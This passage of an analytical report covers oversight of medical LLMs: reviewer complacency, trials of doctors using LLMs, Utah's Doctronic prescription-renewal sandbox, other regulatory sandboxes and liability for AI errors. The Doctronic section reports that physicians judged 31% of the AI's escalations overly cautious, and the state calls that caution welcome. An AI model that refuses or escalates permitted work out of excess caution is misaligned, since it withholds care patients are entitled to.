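| Cases read for each error caught | About 63 | 1,000 |

The better model makes a quarter as many errors, yet patients are no safer. Only ten errors would remain if the reviewer had stayed as watchful as before, but that is hard to do when 199 of every 200 outputs are correct.

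Reviewers also introduce errors. If they wrongly change 0.2% of correct outputs, they add about 20 errors in either column. Review then still lowers the total from 200 to 60 with the older model, but raises it from 50 to 60 with the better one. Review reduces errors only when e × c is greater than (1 − e) × w, where w is the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change.

The catch rate also depends on whether people and models fail on the same cases. Amoei and colleagues give an invented example of 1,000 cases. Only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model in 60, and both in 15, so the model makes 75 errors. A clinician who reached a diagnosis alone and never deferred to the model would catch at most 60 of them, or 80%. If their errors were independent, the clinician would be right in about 68 of the 75.

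Under the proposal, hospitals would measure the overlap between clinician and model errors on their own cases before adopting a tool. This would be useful but demanding. At the error rates in the proposal's example, a clinician and a model with truly independent errors would pass the test in only 3% of 1,000-case audits and 60% of 20,000-case audits.

### When a person makes the system worse

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial with 50 physicians, drew attention to the finding that a model alone scored higher than doctors who used it. Later trials also found this.

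| Trial | Model | Doctors without the LLM | Doctors with the LLM | LLM alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% |

The trials measured different things, so the rows are not comparable. In the middle row, chance could explain the gap between the LLM alone and doctors using it.

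The pattern has exceptions. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with an LLM did better than both the LLM alone and students without it. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes a review of 106 experiments, many outside medicine. On average, people with AI did slightly worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, but outperformed people without AI in 85% of the studies.

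Whether human review has succeeded therefore depends on what it is compared with. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible standards. The higher is that the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, and the lower is that they do no worse than the person alone. The kidney trial easily met the lower standard but not the higher one. The lower standard makes sense for a hospital deciding whether to give its doctors a tool, but the hospital should use the higher one if it is considering letting the tool work alone.

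These results are a serious objection to requiring approval of every output, but weaker evidence for removing the clinician altogether, because in a written case somebody has already questioned and examined the patient, picked out the facts that matter and made sure there is a right answer. The models in the British trial did much worse when members of the public had to supply the facts.

A high score for a model's raw output can also hide the benefit of editing. JUCM reports on a Korean study in which emergency physicians edited discharge notes drafted by an LLM. The edited notes were better than handwritten ones but scored slightly lower for completeness than the unedited drafts (4.23 against 4.34 out of 5). The physicians may have cut some useful detail, but deleting an invented symptom also shortens a note and may make it seem less complete.

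If a model performs better alone on real cases, including dangerous ones, clinicians may do more good by auditing samples and investigating complaints than by approving every output. The clinic would then depend on the audit and the off switch, so it would need both in place before it stopped approving each output.

### Laws that require a human decision

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, lets health insurers deny, delay or change care as medically unnecessary only if a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues makes the decision. Insurers may use AI, but the tool must take the patient's own history and circumstances into account and may not itself refuse care. The law requires human review where a mistake would leave a patient untreated, but not where the software would allow the care.

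The law addresses the reviewer's skill and authority but sets no minimum time for reading a case. A physician who had to sign 200 refusals an hour would have 18 seconds for each.

Under Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, a therapist may use AI to draft a treatment plan if a licensed professional reviews and approves it. But AI may not conduct therapeutic conversations with clients at all, and violations can cost up to $10,000 each. A plan can wait for approval, but approving every message in a live conversation would save a therapist little work over writing the replies. The ban prevents harm from bad AI therapy, but it also prevents any benefit it might offer people who cannot get a therapist.

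A bill in the US Congress would move in the opposite direction. Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (H.R. 238) on 7 January 2025. It would let AI count as a "practitioner" that can prescribe drugs if the state authorizes it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorized it. Modern Action lists the bill's referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce as the latest action. The bill will lapse if it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

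The bill would not by itself allow any AI system to prescribe, and a state could still require a doctor to approve each prescription. But its federal condition may be weaker than it sounds, because clearance through the less demanding 510(k) route would be enough, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview*. In *This Bill Could Make It Legal for AI to Prescribe Medicine* (Stewart, 2025), physicians who study AI said more research was needed before AI could write prescriptions, if it ever should. Utah is already gathering some evidence in a pilot that reduces physicians' review of AI prescription renewals in phases.

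## Experiments under a regulator's supervision

Utah's prescription pilot runs in a regulatory sandbox, which waives some rules for a named company for a limited time. In return, the company accepts limits, reporting requirements and supervision. Sandboxes appeal to regulators who want evidence from real use but don't want to let companies gather it however they like.

A sandbox waives a rule temporarily and only for the participating company, whereas deregulation would lift it for everybody, usually for good. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each agreement covers one company, one product and one set of tasks, and the office can end it at any time.

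A regulator runs a sandbox mainly to learn whether a rule should change, not to test whether a treatment works as a clinical trial does, so it might not ask for a comparison group. A regulator could include a randomized trial in a sandbox, but Utah's agreement with the company Doctronic does not include one.

### What a sandbox needs if anyone is to learn from it

Before a company starts a pilot under a waiver, it and the regulator have to agree on what question the pilot should answer and which result would count as failure. Otherwise, supporters and critics will disagree about whether a year without complaints means the product is safe or that nobody looked for problems. They should keep the number of patients small until the early results are in, and somebody with no stake in the product should check those results. A stopping rule should halt the pilot automatically after a specified event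 or number of errors, because officials who have publicly backed it may be slow to end it. The regulator should also publish the results, including bad ones, since any rule changed because of the pilot will affect patients outside it.

Under the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, an applicant submits a short proposal and then a full one, typically of 20 to 50 pages, which outside clinical and technical reviewers read. Before signing an agreement, the office also tries to make the product fail. After launch, the company sends data every month, and the office expects a public report each quarter that compares how often physicians disagree with the AI and how often they disagree with each other. The Utah Legislature requires the office to report its findings every year before 30 November.

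### What Utah allowed Doctronic to do

Doctronic offers a free chatbot that answers health questions, and it sells video visits with doctors. It told the state that most Utah counties were short of primary care physicians and that routine prescription renewals took up much of those physicians' time. Doctronic and the state signed an agreement in October 2025. The system went live in December, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*, and the state announced it on 6 January 2026.

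The Utah Office of AI Policy published the contract under the title *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, although it is signed. In it, the state's licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI renews a prescription. It also promises not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal for a patient the physician never dealt with.

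The AI may renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system then checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network with records of dispensed drugs. Next, the AI asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. It then either recommends the renewal or refers the case to a physician. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it to a Doctronic physician.

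The original plan had three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a physician would approve every renewal before it reached a pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000, the AI would send renewals directly and physicians would review all of them afterwards.
- After that, physicians would review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but not the scores it needs to reach the next phase. The office therefore started without a fixed standard for failure.

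Doctronic's main evidence beforehand was a study that both of the company's founders helped write, covering 500 urgent-care video visits. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. But urgent care mostly concerns new complaints, while renewing a prescription depends on what has changed since a doctor last saw the patient.

### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports them as percentages and cautions that the sample was small. The table converts the percentages to cases per 1,000 requests.

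| Outcome | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **720 (72%)** |
| First physician agreed | 655 (91% of 720) |
| First physician wanted more information, but the second was satisfied | 43 (6%) |
| Neither physician was satisfied | 22 (3%) |
| **AI escalated the case** | **280 (28%)** |
| Physician agreed with the escalation | 193 (69% of 280) |
| Physician found it overly cautious | 87 (31%) |

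The most important cases are the 22 in which neither physician was satisfied. In a later phase, the AI would have sent those renewals to a pharmacy before any physician saw them. Many might have been harmless, since a physician may want a recent blood test without thinking the drug is dangerous.

The state's 97% agreement rate includes every renewal that either physician considered appropriate. The second physician reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, so a second opinion could only raise the rate. If each physician had objected to a random 9% of renewals, both would have objected to fewer than 1% (0.09 × 0.09). Both objected to 3%, which suggests that some of these cases lacked something a careful doctor would want.

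All the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI missed that a patient had developed kidney disease, the reviewer might miss it too and agree with the wrong decision. An outside physician with the same information would have the same problem. A better test would give some reviewers the patient's full medical record.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated slide presentation for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other and that an independent evaluation had begun. The comparison with other physicians is useful because a 91% agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often two doctors would agree.

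Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. But the state, in a data sheet quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. If Doctronic adjusts the AI, it will have to measure agreement again.

### What "no serious incidents" can show

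After about three months, the Utah Office of AI Policy stated on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. This is more reassuring if the number of cases was large.

Suppose that each renewal has the same chance p of causing a serious incident, and that the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no incidents in n renewals is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

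(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, to one decimal place. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Renewals without a serious incident | Highest rate still plausible (95% limit) |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| 1,250 | 0.24%, or 1 in 417 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A clean record over 250 renewals would therefore rule out only a very dangerous system. At 1,000 renewals a month, Doctronic would need two and a half years to reach 30,000, and the state can let a pilot run for at most three years.

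Even these limits are too optimistic for Doctronic. Many patients quickly return to renew a second or third drug, according to its co-founder, Matt Pavelle, so the cases are not independent. The drugs also differ, and a hundred safe renewals of blood pressure pills provide almost no evidence that renewing a blood thinner is safe. With about 190 drugs on the list, 250 renewals would average little more than one per drug.

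A physician approved every renewal in the first phase, so the record also describes the AI and a physician together and cannot show what would have happened without that approval. The disagreements are better evidence about the AI itself. Doctronic rated their risk on a published scale, and it rated none of those it reported to the state above "minor-to-moderate".

Some harm may also go unreported. A patient who stays on the wrong dose may not fall ill for months, and the doctor most likely to connect the illness to the dose may not know about the renewal. Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their usual doctor, although the renewal appears in Surescripts.

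### The demand for suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the pilot immediately. It complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also disputed the claim that renewals are routine, arguing that a doctor should use each one to check whether the drug still works and whether it is causing side effects or interactions. Without that check, patients may stay on outdated treatment for years.

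The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter and that the board's role was advisory. It said several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch. It mainly argued that patients were already receiving the normal standard of care because a physician still approved every renewal.

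That is a good reason not to stop the first phase, if the physicians were checking carefully. It doesn't answer the board's objection to the later phases, in which the AI would renew a drug before a physician had reviewed the renewal. The state could have continued the first phase and promised not to start the second without the board's agreement. Instead, it invited the board to review the data and comment on future proposals.

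Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, backed the board in May. It feared that physicians under pressure to work quickly would approve the AI's recommendations without proper review, and it wanted records of when they rejected them. It also pointed out that much of the evidence for such systems came from the companies that made them. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

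The two sides also disagreed about who was qualified to decide. Public Citizen said an office of technology policy should defer to the medical board on patient safety. Zach Boyd, the office's director, had told Fierce Healthcare in *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* that his department draws and redraws the lines between professions all the time. Both have a point, since deciding who may renew a prescription is a policy question, but judging whether an AI missed a sign of internal bleeding takes medical knowledge.

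The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. That left Doctronic free to continue, but it doesn't mean the FDA had found the system safe.

### How the state changed the pilot

In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of AI Policy (2026) considered whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's medical record before renewing a prescription. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but not blood tests, blood pressure readings or a doctor's notes. The office decided to require Doctronic only to encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, and to ask those who declined why.

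The office's best argument was that clinicians often approve ordinary renewals with little information. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at each patient, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. A strict requirement could also exclude patients without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. But the office conceded that missing records matter most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats. It also had little data on how carefully doctors review ordinary renewals. The pilot could supply some if its reviewers also judged a sample of ordinary renewals, without knowing which renewals came from the pilot.

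The memo proposed tighter rules for riskier drugs. Doctronic would drop flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban or the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, the AI would have to ask about bleeding and refer the case to a physician if any answer was worrying. These patients would also need current laboratory results and a doctor's visit at about day 90. The memo also said the drug list excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, which seems to conflict with requiring laboratory results for several drugs on it.

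By October the state had removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative found in some headache pills. It had also begun requiring physicians to approve 250 renewals in each group of drugs before that group could leave the first phase, instead of 250 in total. If there are nine groups, as the classes in the agreement's drug list suggest, physicians would approve at least 2,250 renewals in advance. If there were no serious incidents, the rule of three would give an upper limit on their rate of 0.13% for all the groups together, but still 1.2% for each group.

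These changes are evidence that regulators can correct a sandbox while it is running. Critics named particular drugs and the state acted within weeks, which a legislature could hardly have done. However, two of the drugs later removed from the list had been on it at launch, even though the state's clinical reviewers had checked it. The board might have objected sooner if it had seen the list beforehand.

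The Utah Department of Commerce also set clearer pass marks for the next company, Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. It required more than 98% agreement with physicians in the first 250 cases and more than 99% in the next 1,000. If the two companies count agreement in the same way, Doctronic's 91% and its more generous figure of 97% would both have missed these thresholds.

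Requiring such high agreement may create a different problem. If two physicians agree only about 91% of the time, an AI that perfectly imitated a good physician would also score about 91%. Legion's narrower list of drugs may produce easier cases. If it doesn't, the simplest way to reach 98% would be for the reviewers to object less often. The office could avoid this by requiring the AI to do at least as well as a second physician and by setting a separate limit on dangerous errors.

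### From renewals to first prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah announced three more pilots. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that they could eventually allow AI to provide care plans and medicines without human review. August AI would handle prescription renewals, Expect Fitness would design pelvic floor therapy, and Nolla Health would issue first prescriptions for acne.

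Nolla's AI analyses photographs of an adult's face and answers to set questions, then selects a treatment from an approved list. It can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, and must refuse patients who have severe acne or are pregnant or breastfeeding. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes alone and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians review a sample of its decisions each week.

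The state describes stricter safeguards. By its account, two physicians approve every prescription at first, and the company can advance only after at least 95% agreement and no missed exclusions over hundreds of cases. If the first stage does end at 100 patients, the estimate of the agreement rate will be imprecise, since 95 agreements out of 100 would be compatible with a true rate from about 89% to 98%.

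The new pilots have a better stopping rule than Doctronic's original agreement, which let either side end it but named no event that would halt it. Companies must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians must then go back to approving every case. Outside auditors and academic health organizations, which the Utah Department of Commerce announced together with the pilots, will examine records of the AI's decisions. Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health were among the evaluators that signed contracts to test tools and report back.

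Acne is a sensible place to start, because a poor choice of cream rarely does lasting harm. But the results from May all came from supervised renewals, so the state was relying on Nolla's narrow scope more than on lessons from Doctronic.

### Sandboxes in Britain, Europe and Washington

Other regulators use "sandbox" for different arrangements. Britain's MHRA opened its sandbox, the AI Airlock, in 2024 to study AI devices that don't fit existing rules well. The first group of products included a Philips tool that drafts the conclusions of radiology reports and a tool that answers clinicians' questions from guidelines. Companies in the Airlock get the regulator's help with testing but no exemption from device law.

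The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes, originally by August 2026. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith avoids fines under the Act, but it remains liable for harm, and a medical product must still meet device law. When it leaves the sandbox, the company gets a report it can use to help show compliance. Spain started early and chose 12 AI systems for its sandbox in 2025.

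In December 2025, the FDA announced TEMPO, a pilot for digital devices that help treat chronic conditions. The agency may choose not to enforce some requirements, including premarket authorization, while makers collect data on how patients do. It planned to accept up to about ten makers in each of four clinical areas. TEMPO is tied to a Medicare programme that pays for better health outcomes, so participants have a financial reason to measure them.

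| | What the company gains | Early exposure of patients | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | Relief from state licensing rules | Real patients, with physician approval at first | Agreement rates from supervised use; no firm evidence of benefit |
| AI Airlock | Advice and joint testing | Can be low, because tests can use simulations | Lessons on testing and monitoring LLM products |
| EU sandboxes | Guidance and protection from AI Act fines | Depends on the agreed plan | Mostly practical guidance, from Spain's early start |
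| TEMPO | Possible relief from federal device rules | Real patients from the start | Too early to judge; the Medicare programme was due to begin in July 2026 |

Britain's Airlock and the EU sandboxes mainly help companies work out how to meet the rules, while Utah and TEMPO relax rules to observe the effects. The Airlock puts fewer patients at risk but can reveal less about how patients behave. TEMPO will measure outcomes instead of agreement with doctors, so it could produce the strongest evidence about health if the FDA requires a fair comparison.

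### Objections to the approach

Critics worry that a temporary pilot will become permanent before anyone has shown that it works. In *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Stanford law professor Michelle Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a company gradually changes an accepted tool without facing the original scrutiny. Utah's agreements do expire, and the state must approve each extension. It has also put Mello on its advisory group. But by the time it presented its slides to the medical board, it had about 40 new proposals to assess, and every approval makes it harder for a small office to check each company's data closely.

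The office also has conflicting duties, since the legislature told it both to protect the public and to foster innovation. If the office cancelled a pilot it had promoted, it would seem to have chosen badly. Outside evaluators reduce this problem, provided they can publish their findings without permission from the office or the company.

A legal objection is harder for Utah to answer by itself. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's product was a medical device that needed FDA review. The question is serious because Nolla's software deals directly with patients, so the FDA's exemption for decision support doesn't cover it. Utah says its agreements don't affect the FDA's authority. If so, the pilots depend partly on the FDA continuing not to act, and a new commissioner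 could decide to act.

Supporters reply that the present system already harms patients. The state's May memo cites an estimate that links 125,000 US deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed, and Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. If AI renewals prevented even a small share of these deaths, delaying them would lead to avoidable deaths.

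The pilot as designed may not be able to test this claim. The state promised in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* to track whether patients got their refills on time and kept taking their drugs. But people who choose an AI renewal may be more organised, or more desperate, than those who don't, and the office acknowledges that it cannot yet account for this. The office could offer the service to a randomly chosen half of eligible patients first and compare pharmacy records for both halves six months later. Missed refills are far more common than serious injuries, so a few thousand patients might be enough to show whether the service helps, though too few to show that it is safe.

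## Who answers for errors and who may be exposed to them

Utah agreed in advance which of its rules it would waive for Doctronic and who could stop the pilot. Most companies that bring an LLM into healthcare have no such agreement. If their product injures a patient, lawyers, insurers and perhaps a court have to work out who pays.

Trial and error is easier to defend when the people running the trial pay for its errors. Suppose a company could spend $200,000 on a test that would prevent ten injuries, each costing a patient $100,000. The test would prevent $1 million of harm, so it is worth running. But if the company expects to pay for only 10% of the harm its product does, the test would save it $100,000, and the company would make more money by skipping the test. It has a financial reason to run the test only if it expects to pay for more than 20% of the harm.

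### One error and five parties

In a hypothetical case, a hospital switches a patient from one blood thinner, warfarin, to another, apixaban. An LLM tool drafts her discharge instructions and lists both drugs. Her doctor skims the draft and signs it. She takes both drugs for a week and has a brain bleed. The developer of the foundation model had updated it a few days earlier, making it more likely to copy drugs from out-of-date lists.

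| Party | How it could have prevented the injury | Possible claim against it in the US | What it stands to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model developer | Warn product makers before the update | Negligence or a defective product, if the patient can trace the injury to the model | Probably little |
| Product maker | Retest the tool, or have ordinary software compare each draft with the current drug list | Negligence or a defective product | Damages, unless its contract passes them to the hospital |
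| Hospital | Test the tool on its own records and give doctors time to read the drafts | Negligence in choosing or running the tool, and usually the negligence of doctors it employs | Damages, mostly through its insurer |
| Doctor | Compare the draft with the drug list | Malpractice, if a reasonably careful doctor would have noticed | Damages, mostly through an insurer, and reputation |
| Patient | Ask a pharmacist, if she suspected a mistake | None | Her health, and any loss she can't recover |

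The patient's easiest claim is probably against the doctor. Courts have long handled malpractice cases, and another doctor could testify that the patient's doctor should have noticed two blood thinners on one list. A speaker on an American Medical Association panel, quoted by Medical Economics, said doctors who use AI should understand that they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes".

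A claim against either company would be harder to prove. Glenn Cohen, the Harvard law professor, told Medical Brief that a patient may struggle to find out how the product works, to propose a reasonable alternative design, or to show that the AI caused the injury. An LLM adds another difficulty, because the same request may produce a correct draft the next time. The patient may be unable to show what went wrong unless the hospital kept the original draft and a record of the model version.

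The product maker may also have trouble proving the developer's fault, since the maker often knows little about the foundation model, as Helsedirektoratet (Norway's health directorate) notes.

Cohen adds that the parties may blame each other, and that their contracts may already determine who pays. In an indemnification clause, one party promises to cover another's losses. If the hospital agreed to indemnify the product maker and the patient won her case against the maker, the hospital would pay.

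A contract can also help a company avoid liability. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama case in which a patient died after screening with software that looked for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. An LLM company has reason to include such a term, because leaving the decision to a clinician can help keep its product outside device rules and can help the company in court if the product harms someone.

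Not every court will accept this defence. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country were concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. He said the outcome depends partly on how responsibility is shared when several parties build a system and how anyone proves fault in an opaque model.

Regulatory review can also change who pays for errors. The US Supreme Court held in 2008 that the FDA's full premarket approval blocks many state lawsuits over a device's safety. Devices that take the lighter 510(k) route generally lack this protection, as do products outside device law. A company that avoids full review therefore remains more exposed to lawsuits, at least in principle, but this trade-off is reasonable only if injured patients can win them.

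The European Union has tried to make it easier for patients to win claims. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. A patient must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume it once the patient has shown that it is likely. The directive also covers defects caused by updates that the manufacturer controls, as in the discharge example.

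### What doctors and hospitals want

In December 2025 the American Hospital Association (AHA) told the FDA that the companies behind AI tools should be responsible for whether those tools keep working properly, because hospitals find it hard to spot flaws in a system whose workings they can't see. It wanted standards that set performance measures for vendors, define when a result should trigger further evaluation, and require vendors to keep users informed. In October 2026, doctors' and hospitals' groups urged the FDA to hold makers responsible. The AHA sent the agency more recommendations on 19 October, according to AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026).

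But in its December letter, the AHA also asked the FDA to confirm that these standards would not apply to administrative tools or to decision support that falls outside device law. It argued that extra requirements would be impractical because hospitals often build decision support for a specific problem and may use it for only six months. That is a fair point about tools hospitals build themselves, but many of the LLM products they buy also fall into these two groups. Under the AHA's proposal, vendors of those products would have no federal duty to monitor them, leaving the work to hospitals that the AHA says can't easily do it.

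In *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, Bruce (2026) reports that the American Medical Association published a liability framework in late October that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. This position is less one-sided than the slogan "developers, not doctors" suggests. The framework also targets the indemnification clauses that vendors put in their contracts. Addressing these clauses may matter more than dividing responsibility, since a law that made vendors liable would achieve little if hospitals had already promised to reimburse them.

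The association argues that doctors should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from clinical AI when much of its development and deployment is outside their control, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). Jesse Ehrenfeld, an AMA leader, had made a similar argument to TechNation, saying it seemed "misguided" to place all the liability on the end user when an algorithm's output causes a problem.

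In November the AMA went further and called for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and to disclose their products' limits and performance. The AMA thinks a hospital, insurer or vendor that requires doctors to use a product should answer for the resulting errors.

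This is convincing when a doctor has no way to check the AI, because the threat of a lawsuit can't make doctors catch errors they never see. The association gives the example of a recommendation that looks sensible but is based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. A system that sorts patients by urgency may also misjudge a case without the attending doctor knowing.

It is less convincing in the discharge example, because the doctor could have compared the draft with the drug list in a minute. Whether the AMA's shield would apply depends on the words "as intended". If the maker intends doctors to read every draft, a doctor who skims one is not using the tool as intended. A maker could remove much of the shield's protection by instructing doctors to verify every line, even if no hospital gives them the time. Legislators could prevent this by making the test what a careful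 doctor could have checked in the time available.

Compulsory insurance may be the AMA's most useful proposal. A start-up with little money cannot compensate many patients, so the prospect of a large judgment may not influence it much. An insurer would want to see test results before covering the company and could charge more if they were poor. But insurers have few past claims involving LLMs on which to base their prices, so early premiums could be far too high or too low.

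According to AMA guidance, a federal civil rights rule also requires doctors to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. In *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it*, the AMA objects that the rule exposes doctors to penalties for relying on such tools. Doctors can hardly test a model for bias across thousands of patients themselves, so they would depend on what the maker or the hospital tells them.

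### What makers can say in reply

Makers can argue that hospitals control how people use their tools. In the discharge example, the hospital decided which records the tool could read, whether doctors received training, and how long they had to check a draft. Cohen's comments to the Harvard Gazette support this. He said that how a hospital implements medical AI is key to its performance, and that results may vary greatly with staffing, training and users' experience.

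The industry's formal comments focus more on regulation. AdvaMed still opposes monitoring duties that ignore a product's actual risk, Bettelheim reports, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the FDA's risk ratings to reflect who checks an output. Under either position, a company could argue that a careful hospital makes a product safer.

The FDA's advisers have not settled whether responsibility lies with manufacturers or with the health systems that use the devices. Panel members debated this at their November 2024 meeting, according to RAPS. Peter Elkin, a professor of biomedical informatics at the University at Buffalo, thought local governance was probably more important than national governance because values are often local.

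The makers' argument works well for a fault that appears at one hospital, such as a tool reading the wrong field in its records, but badly for the update in the discharge example, which reached every customer at once. The maker could have found the update's fault with one test, while each hospital would have needed its own. If courts made whoever could have prevented an injury most cheaply pay for it, the maker would pay for injuries caused by the update and the hospital for those caused by a bad installation. In the discharge example, the doctor might still owe a share for missing an obvious error.

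### What local checking costs

Whoever is liable, hospitals still have to decide which tools to install. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance on how to do this. They ask hospitals to test AI tools and keep monitoring them, checking more often where the risk to patients is higher. Cohen says a hospital following the guidance would need a committee from several disciplines to measure errors, harm and bias across groups of patients.

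The guidance is voluntary, but hospitals have reason to heed it because they rely on accreditation to bill Medicare and Medicaid. Cohen sees it as a sign that the Joint Commission may eventually make such rules part of accreditation. He thinks the recommendations are pretty good but probably infeasible for many hospitals if taken seriously.

Cost is the main obstacle. Cohen has heard quotes of $300,000 to $500,000 for vetting one complex algorithm. At that price, a hospital with ten would spend $3 million to $5 million before paying for any monitoring. Most US hospitals are small community hospitals, and those with few specialists might benefit most from AI. But Cohen fears that patients will get useful AI only if they live near a large academic centre, even though developers may have trained it on data from patients everywhere. The AHA told the FDA that many hospitals with few resources,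 including rural ones, had not deployed AI tools at all.

Much of the spending would also be repetitive. If 1,000 hospitals each spent $300,000 to vet the same tool, they would spend $300 million in total. If half of that work were the same at every hospital and only had to be done once, the total would fall to about $150 million. The Biden administration favoured "assurance labs", private organisations that would test algorithms to agreed standards. Cohen says the Trump administration accepts the problem exists but has signalled that it dislikes this solution.

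The AMA has produced an eight-step toolkit with worksheets and sample policies (Fierce Healthcare, *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems*). It should save a small hospital some work in writing its AI rules, but the hospital would still need staff who can test a model.

Many US hospitals use predictive models without testing them locally. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in Health Affairs in January 2025 that, in a 2023 survey, 61% of hospitals using such models had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias. The survey did not cover LLMs, which are likely to be harder to test. A hospital can compare a predicted risk with what happened to the patient, but someone has to read an LLM's discharge summary to find its mistakes.

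### When a test on patients counts as research

A hospital that tests a tool may have to ask an ethics committee first. The main US rules on research with people, known as the Common Rule, apply to research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and many hospitals follow them for all their research. The rules define research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Research on identifiable patients usually needs an ethics committee's review and the patients' consent.

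Quality improvement falls outside the definition if the hospital only wants to improve its own care. Because the distinction depends on purpose, two hospitals can do almost the same thing to patients under different rules.

| What the hospital does with a discharge tool | Likely status in the US |
|---|---|
| Installs it everywhere and waits for complaints | Ordinary care |
| Tries it on two wards and compares error rates to decide whether to keep it | Usually quality improvement |
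| Assigns wards at random to find out whether such tools work in hospitals generally | Research |
| Studies the safety of an unauthorized tool that counts as a medical device | Usually an FDA-regulated investigation, whoever pays for it |

Under federal guidance, publishing the results does not by itself turn quality improvement into research, but the line is hard to draw in practice. Researchers at Johns Hopkins helped Michigan hospitals adopt a checklist that greatly reduced catheter infections, and they measured the results. In 2007 the federal office for research protections decided that the project was research and had needed proper ethics review. The researchers stopped collecting data until the office let the work continue in early 2008. Penda's first study would raise similar questions under US rules, because Penda was improving its own clinics but also randomized its clinicians and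 published the results for others to use.

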